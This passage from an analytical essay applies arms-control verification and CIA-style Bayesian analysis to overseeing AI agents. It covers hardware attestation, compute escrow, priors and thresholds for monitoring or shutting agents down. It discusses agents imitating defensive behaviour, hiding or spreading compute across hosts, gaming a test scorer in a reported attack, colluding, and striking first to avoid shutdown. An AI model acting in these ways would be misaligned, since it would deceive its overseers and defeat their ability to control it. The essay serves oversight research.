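Daley wants the same property in AI monitoring and calls it *filterability*. The monitoring system should separate the fact that matters from everything else an inspector might learn. The inspected party should also be able to verify what the system collected, kept and passed on, so it does not have to rely on the inspector's promise to ignore the rest.

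An agent might need to show that no site holds more than a tenth of its machines. Each provider could send a signed count to a neutral program, which would answer yes or no without naming the sites. Cryptographic methods called *zero-knowledge proofs* can show that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. But a judge who can ask unlimited questions can repeat the test for 9 percent, 8 percent and so on until she knows the largest site's share. Daley therefore recommends testing how much leaks through repeated questions and through combination with other data, such as satellite images and power records.

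He doubts that better technology will always make agreement easier. Software that can find a forbidden training run in a set of records can also find secrets in them, and a government must consider what future software might extract from records its rival has stored. It may therefore share less, which leaves the rival less certain and more inclined to demand access. An agent that feared a rival would have the same reason to insist on early deletion of any records it shared.

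No technical test can determine how much doubt a judge should accept. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many inspections were needed to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, but the limits of the instruments did not determine either number. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. A judge and an agent would do better to agree in advance on how much evidence is enough, since an opponent of any agreement can always describe one more way to cheat.

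### What the hardware can prove

*Hardware attestation* is a statement about a chip that the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it. Some data-centre chips already on sale, including recent NVIDIA GPUs, can attest to their identity and to the basic software that controls them. This helps a judge confirm that a machine is the one the agent declared and that nobody has replaced its control software. It doesn't show what the machine's work is for, and an owner with physical access might extract the key.

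The power and activity monitors from 2026 add evidence about the kind of work a chip is doing, but researchers have tested them only on small numbers of chips or in simulations. Daley also mentions recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. Whether anyone can filter information well enough to satisfy two hostile governments remains, in his word, "conjecture".

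Chips that would block forbidden work are still only a proposal. Patell and Guest discuss one family of designs, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, and cite a 2025 estimate that the technology might take several years to develop. Training an AI model to refuse such work is possible now but much less dependable. Users often find ways around the training, and anyone who has the model's parameters can remove it cheaply. Even a model that reliably refuses might still help to build a successor that lacks this training.

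Proving that an agent has no undeclared machines is harder still, because signed statements from its declared chips can't show whether it has others. Patell and Guest say that ruling out secret data centres in a state might require tracking large amounts of compute across the country. An agent with a thousand accelerators would be a far smaller target to find.

Three of the four requests can still begin without new chips. Providers can already block connections, delay changes and hold machines that customers use remotely. These controls cover only the holdings the judge knows about, and the judge has to trust whoever operates the controls.

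### Whether an agent is easier to check than a state

Patell and Guest regard escrow as a drastic step for a state, because it would put important national assets in foreign hands. An agent that rents its servers already depends on an outside provider, which holds the usage records and can turn the machines off, usually without asking the agent's permission. The provider also knows where the machines are, so it can confirm their location to an overseer without revealing it to a rival.

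A state that disarms may have to survive alone, but an AI agent may have an overseer who can restore it from backups or cut off whoever attacks it. That would ease Montgomery's difficulty, but only if the agent can expect the help to arrive.

In other respects an agent is harder to check than a state. It can copy its software to another country overnight, or divide its resources among several hosting companies that each think they have seen all of them, which a state can't do with an army. If the agent owns its hardware, it may also control the records, so the judge again needs access that the agent can refuse.

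Access to the records is also not enough if the people who read them explain away the warning signs, as OpenAI's responders did before the attack on Hugging Face. A provider may have less reason to look closely if the agent is a large customer.

A provider might be most useful when two rival agents both rent from it. It could confirm to each that the other's reach was limited, without revealing how the other's resources were arranged. Coe and Vaynman say that a third-party monitor could in principle avoid the conflict between transparency and security, if both sides trust it to report cheating and to keep everything else secret. Iraq had good reason to doubt that a monitor would keep its secrets. If a cloud company also develops AI agents, its competitors would have reason to doubt both its reporting and its secrecy.

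## Combining the cues and deciding

By now a judge may know where an agent keeps its servers, which outside systems it can enter and how it replied when she asked it to rearrange its holdings. Each of these facts shifts her estimate of the agent's purpose, and she has to combine them before deciding what to do. CIA analysts tested a method for this in the late 1960s and 1970s while estimating the chance of war between other countries.

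### Bayes' theorem

The method relies on Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, writes it in terms of odds:

$$R = P \times L$$

*P* is the odds on a hypothesis before the analyst considers a piece of evidence, *L* is the likelihood ratio of that evidence, and *R* is the odds afterwards. If troops are twice as likely to move to a border when war is imminent as when it isn't, the move doubles the odds of war. An analyst who had put the chance of war at 10 percent, which is odds of 1 to 9, would now put the odds at 2 to 9, or about 18 percent.

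The analyst judges only how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis, and arithmetic determines the conclusion. Zlotnick thought this would make people less inclined to defend opinions they had already put on record.

Some evidence that sounds alarming barely changes the odds. In *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, Schweitzer describes how the CIA used Bayesian analysis to follow the risk of war in the Middle East. In his worked example, an analyst sees a 10 percent chance that Israel is planning to attack Syria within 30 days. Israel's finance minister then says that the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks such a remark is 99 percent likely if Israel is planning an attack and 80 percent likely if it isn't. The remark therefore raises the probability that Israel is planning an attack only to 12 percent.

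The CIA's trials did not show that the method forecasts well. In *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, Fisk describes a trial from September 1969, when some intelligence officers expected a Soviet attack on China. Each week, six analysts estimated the chance of war directly and also rated the latest evidence, from which Bayes' theorem gave a second estimate. For five of the six, the second estimate was always lower, and no attack came. Schweitzer's reports had predicted only that wars would not happen. A method that always gave low odds of war would have done well in both cases. Fisk concluded, more modestly, that the method could serve as an accounting system, because it recorded which evidence each analyst had relied on.

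### What to write down before looking

The judge starts by listing the purposes the agent might have. The five described earlier are a reasonable list, but she should leave room for others. Schweitzer quotes the elder von Moltke, the Prussian general, as telling his officers that an enemy with three courses open to him usually takes a fourth. The agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently did so to learn how a test's scorer worked, which does not fit neatly under any of the five purposes.

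An analyst deciding whether to stop an agent can group the two kinds of attack as "offensive" and everything else as "defensive". But a broad group can make evidence too easy to explain away. Zlotnick imagines an analyst watching a large country that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. By then, the analyst has decided that the large country must be bullying if it isn't going to invade, and troops fit bullying almost as well as invasion.

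Suppose the analyst began with 10 percent for invasion, 20 percent for bullying and 70 percent for leaving the neighbour alone (invented figures). If the threats rule out leaving the neighbour alone and fit the other two equally well, the chance of invasion rises to 10 in 30, or 33 percent, before any troops move. The analyst would be wrong to transfer the whole 70 percent to bullying and keep invasion at 10. Similarly, a judge who decides that an agent's strange new connection must be a customer should check how likely she thought such a customer was before she saw the connection.

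Next the judge needs a *prior*, the probability of an offensive purpose before she considers the arrangement. Fisk's six analysts started with priors ranging from 20 to 85 percent for the same war in the same month. Nobody has counted how many AI agents turn out to be offensive, so she should try several priors and see whether her decision changes. None should be zero because, as Schweitzer points out, no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

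She should also write down the likelihood ratio for each cue before she checks whether the agent shows it. Otherwise her existing opinion may affect the rating. Zlotnick suggests that an analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never be so foolish as to send missiles to Cuba would also have doubted the refugees who said they had seen them. Analysts may still disagree after writing down their ratings, but they can see which cues they disagree about. In Fisk's trial, one analyst thought a visit to Peking by the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was irrelevant, while another considered it a strong sign that there would be no war.

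### Cues with a common cause

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the cues are independent among agents with the same purpose. For example, encrypted backups, locked server rooms and a spare site might each be four times as likely in a defensive agent as in an offensive one. If they were independent, finding all three would lower the probability of an offensive purpose from 10 percent to about 0.2 percent. If a single insurance contract required all three, they would count as one cue, and the probability would fall only to about 2.7 percent.

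Fisk's trial dealt with overlapping reports by merging them. When one analyst listed a Soviet diplomatic probe and another listed a contact between Soviet and American officials, the master list had one entry for both. Schweitzer told his analysts to rate only one of any overlapping items.

For cues that overlap only partly, the judge can rate the second among agents that already show the first:

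$$L_{1,2} = L_1 \times \frac{P(\text{cue 2} \mid \text{cue 1, offensive})}{P(\text{cue 2} \mid \text{cue 1, defensive})}$$

Suppose that, among agents with encrypted backups, 90 in 100 offensive ones and 95 in 100 defensive ones also lock their server rooms. Finding the locks then barely changes the odds that an agent is offensive, multiplying them by about 0.95.

The absence of a cue also counts as evidence. News reports usually leave out what did not happen, so Schweitzer sometimes also asked how likely it was, under each hypothesis, that only the listed events would occur.

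### A worked example with imitation

Take 1,000 imaginary agents, of which 100 are offensive, so the prior is 10 percent. A "defensive look" is a single merged cue, such as narrow reach together with slow conversion. It appears in 80 percent of defensive agents and 20 percent of offensive ones. The probability that an agent with this look is offensive is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.02}{0.74} \approx 2.7\%$$

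740 agents have the look, and 20 of them are offensive. Of the 260 without it, 80 are offensive, or 30.8 percent.

If half of the offensive agents imitate defenders perfectly, all 50 imitators have the look, as do 10 of the other 50 offensive agents. The probability that an agent is offensive is then 60 in 780, or 7.7 percent, if it has the look, and 40 in 220, or 18.2 percent, if it doesn't.

If every offensive agent imitates perfectly, 100 of the 820 agents that look defensive are offensive. That is 12.2 percent, compared with 10 percent of all agents, so looking defensive is slightly suspicious. This happens because all the imitators look defensive, while a fifth of real defenders do not. Cleverer imitators would look defensive only 80 percent of the time, as real defenders do, and the judge would then learn nothing from whether an agent looks defensive.

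The results depend heavily on the prior:

| Prior | Look, no imitation | Look, half imitate | Look, all imitate | No look, no imitation | No look, half imitate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 1.3% | 3.8% | 6.2% | 17.4% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 7.7% | 12.2% | 30.8% | 18.2% |
| 20% | 5.9% | 15.8% | 23.8% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| 40% | 14.3% | 33.3% | 45.5% | 72.7% | 57.1% |

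### The threshold for action

A probability does not tell the judge what to do until she has compared the costs of her possible mistakes. Let *F* be the cost of wrongly confronting a defensive agent, for example by shutting it down, and *M* the cost of missing an attack. If confronting an offensive agent always stops it and costs nothing else, she should confront when the probability of an offensive purpose exceeds

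$$p^* = \frac{F}{F + M}$$

With *F* at 20 and *M* at 80, the threshold for confronting an agent is a 20 percent probability that it is offensive. At the 10 percent prior, an agent without the defensive look has a 30.8 percent probability of being offensive if no offensive agents imitate that look, so she should confront it. If half of them imitate it, the probability for an agent with the same arrangement falls to 18.2 percent, and she should not. The decision changes once about 44 percent of offensive agents imitate the look.

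This is no reason to relax. There are still 100 offensive agents, but 60 of them are now among those that look defensive.

For an agent without the look, this reversal happens at any prior between about 5.9 and 11.1 percent. Under either assumption about imitation, the judge would leave the agent alone at a prior of 3 percent and confront it at 15 percent, so she would not need to settle how common imitation is at those priors.

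### Rosato's objection

In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, the political scientist Rosato (2014) argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. He gives his reasons in International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*. Only a handful of people know a state's plans. Great powers have several missions, so they need a mix of weapons and cannot choose defensive ones just to reassure others. Aggressive states try to look peaceful, and peaceful ones may try to look aggressive to deter attackers. Even a correct reading may soon be out of date, because leaders change their minds or lose office.

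Even knowing that a state wants only security would not show whether it will attack. Sebastian Rosato points out in an interview with Zhang (2017), *Sebastian Rosato on the US-China Collision Course*, that a state can seek security by cooperating with its rivals or by destroying them, and that the United States considered doing both with the Soviet Union early in the Cold War. His *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (2026) concludes that the security dilemma almost always makes great powers compete.

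Much of this applies to AI agents. An overseer can often read an agent's records and written reasoning, which is more than a rival state can do, but the Hugging Face investigators had both the records and the reasoning and still disagreed with OpenAI about the motive. Defensive agents that try to look dangerous would also weaken the evidence. If 30 percent of defensive agents did not look defensive, instead of 20 percent, the 30.8 percent in the example would fall to 22.9 percent.

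Yoder and Haynes reply that rational states cannot ignore a signal that benign states send more often than hostile ones, so they cannot simply assume the worst. In their experiment, even the overcautious players trusted the other player more after that player cooperated. Their trust rose by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.25 among players who had cooperated themselves.

Several weak cues may also be more reliable together than separately. Rosato's chapter *Against Optimism* addresses this claim. Three independent cues, each with a likelihood ratio of two, would raise a 10 percent prior to 47 percent. But an imitator would probably fake all three together, and a judge who treated them as independent would then count the same deception three times.

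Partial information is useful only if it changes what the judge should do. If she leaves all 1,000 agents alone, the 100 attacks cause a loss of 8,000. If no offensive agents imitate the defensive look and she confronts only the agents without it, she wrongly confronts 180 and misses 20 attacks, for a total loss of 5,200. The cue reduces the loss by 2,800 even though it is far from certain. When half the offensive agents imitate the look, the same policy produces a loss of 8,400, so she does better to ignore the cue.

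Her choice also depends on *M*, the harm from a missed attack. With *F* at 20 and no imitation, the cue affects her choice only if *M* is between 45 and 720. Below that range she should leave every agent alone, and above it she should confront every one. When half the attackers imitate defenders, the range shrinks to between 90 and 240. Rosato's pessimism is therefore most persuasive where disguise is common or an attack would be catastrophic.

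The 2003 invasion of Iraq may show how a very high *M* affects a decision. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that American officials were not certain that Saddam Hussein was developing banned weapons, but could not rule it out. If the feared loss is large enough, even a small probability seems enough to justify confrontation. But the simple threshold leaves out a danger of confronting everyone, which is that agents that expect to be shut down have more reason to strike first.

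### Responses short of confrontation

A judge usually has more than two choices. Suppose that closer monitoring costs 2 per agent and lets her stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The expected cost of each response is then:

| Probability of offensive purpose | Leave alone | Monitor more closely | Confront |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | **2.2** | 3.1 | 19.5 |
| 7.7% | 6.2 | **5.1** | 18.5 |
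| 12.2% | 9.8 | **6.9** | 17.6 |
| 18.2% | 14.5 | **9.3** | 16.4 |
| 30.8% | 24.6 | 14.3 | **13.8** |

Monitoring is the response with the lowest loss between 5 and 30 percent. It also makes her rely less on guessing how many agents imitate. At 30.8 percent, the loss from confrontation is lower by only half a point, so mistakenly choosing to monitor would do little harm.

She could instead ask the agent to rearrange its holdings. In the invented figures used earlier, 80 in 100 defensive agents and 40 in 100 offensive ones would agree. If the probability that the agent is offensive is 18.2 percent, agreement would lower it to 10 percent and refusal would raise it to 40 percent, so the answer could decide whether she confronts the agent. If the probability is 2.7 percent, refusal would raise it only to 7.7 percent, which would justify closer monitoring but not confrontation.

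If half of the offensive agents imitate the defensive look, 220 agents are left without it. Asking those agents to change their arrangement and confronting only the ones that refuse would cost 2,000, not counting what the change costs agents that agree. Monitoring all 220 would cost about the same, at 2,040. But if the new arrangement also stopped half of the 16 offensive agents that agreed to it, the cost of asking would fall to 1,360.

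The best response also depends on why the agent might attack. Glaser (2024) says in *Fear Factor* that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but that an insecure state is harder to deal with because of the security dilemma. A threat of shutdown might restrain an agent that would attack for gain, but one that would attack because it expects a shutdown may need a credible promise that it can keep running within agreed limits.

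### How to notice errors

Double counting often makes the estimate jump suddenly after several reports arrive together. To check for this, the judge can pick one underlying fact, such as the insurance contract, and ask how many of her cues depend on it. If most of them do, she has fewer independent cues than she thought.

*Mirror-imaging* means assuming that someone else shares one's own priorities. Scobell and He (2026) warn American analysts against assuming that China's priorities match America's. A judge who keeps finding an agent's behaviour irrational may be making this mistake. For instance, she might expect any agent to protect itself, and be baffled by the agents in the Hugging Face attack that risked failing their own tests to help the others.

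Scobell and He also criticise analysts who look at China's capabilities and infer the most extreme ambitions. With AI agents, this error shows up as an estimate of hostile purpose that rises whenever holdings grow, even if a harmless agent would have grown just as much. Capability still matters to the decision, because a stronger agent could do more damage. If such growth doubles *M* from 80 to 160, the threshold falls from 20 to about 11 percent, but the probability of hostile purpose stays the same, because raising it too would count the growth twice.

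Some changes in capability are evidence of purpose. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo describes a "capabilities thesis", according to which a large change in armaments, such as a unilateral cut, is credible evidence of a state's intentions. In Bayesian terms, a cut is evidence if states with some intentions would be more likely to make it than states with others.

A checklist should include items that could lower the estimate, which the RYaN catalogue largely lacked. A judge can test her ratings before looking by averaging the possible results, weighted by their chances. The average must equal the prior. In the example without imitation, 74 percent of agents have the look and would end at 2.7 percent, while 26 percent lack it and would end at 30.8 percent, which averages to the prior of 10 percent. If the judge expects to become more suspicious whatever she finds, at least one of her ratings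 is wrong.

Analysts can also adjust their ratings to get the answer they want. Schweitzer found that this was rare and happened when the charts showed each calculated estimate under the analyst's name. It almost stopped after the CIA removed the names and gave analysts a separate, signed chart for their hunches.

### Setting a date for review

Evidence about purpose goes out of date. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders said publicly that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Zlotnick observes that even someone who believed this assurance should not have treated it as a permanent commitment, since governments reconsider their decisions. Schweitzer's team asked about the next 30 days, so it regularly dropped old evidence and recalculated from the starting estimates, which the analysts also updated occasionally.

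The judge can base a review date on how fast she thinks agents change. If 1 in 100 defensive agents turned offensive each month and none turned back, an agent with a 2.7 percent chance of being offensive today would pass 5 percent in the third month, the level at which closer monitoring becomes worthwhile. It would pass the 20 percent threshold in the twentieth month. On these invented figures, she should look again after two months.

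The review should be brought forward when an event may change an agent's purpose. Zlotnick's example is President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against putting missiles in Cuba. Kennedy was more likely to give such warnings if missiles were on their way, so an analyst who updated mechanically would have raised the odds of missiles, although Kennedy hoped the warnings would make missiles less likely. In such cases, Zlotnick advises the analyst to imagine even odds before the event and directly estimate the odds after it. A judge who has just threatened to shut an agent down could do the same. If the agent's owner replaces the model that runs it, the judge should set a new prior at once.
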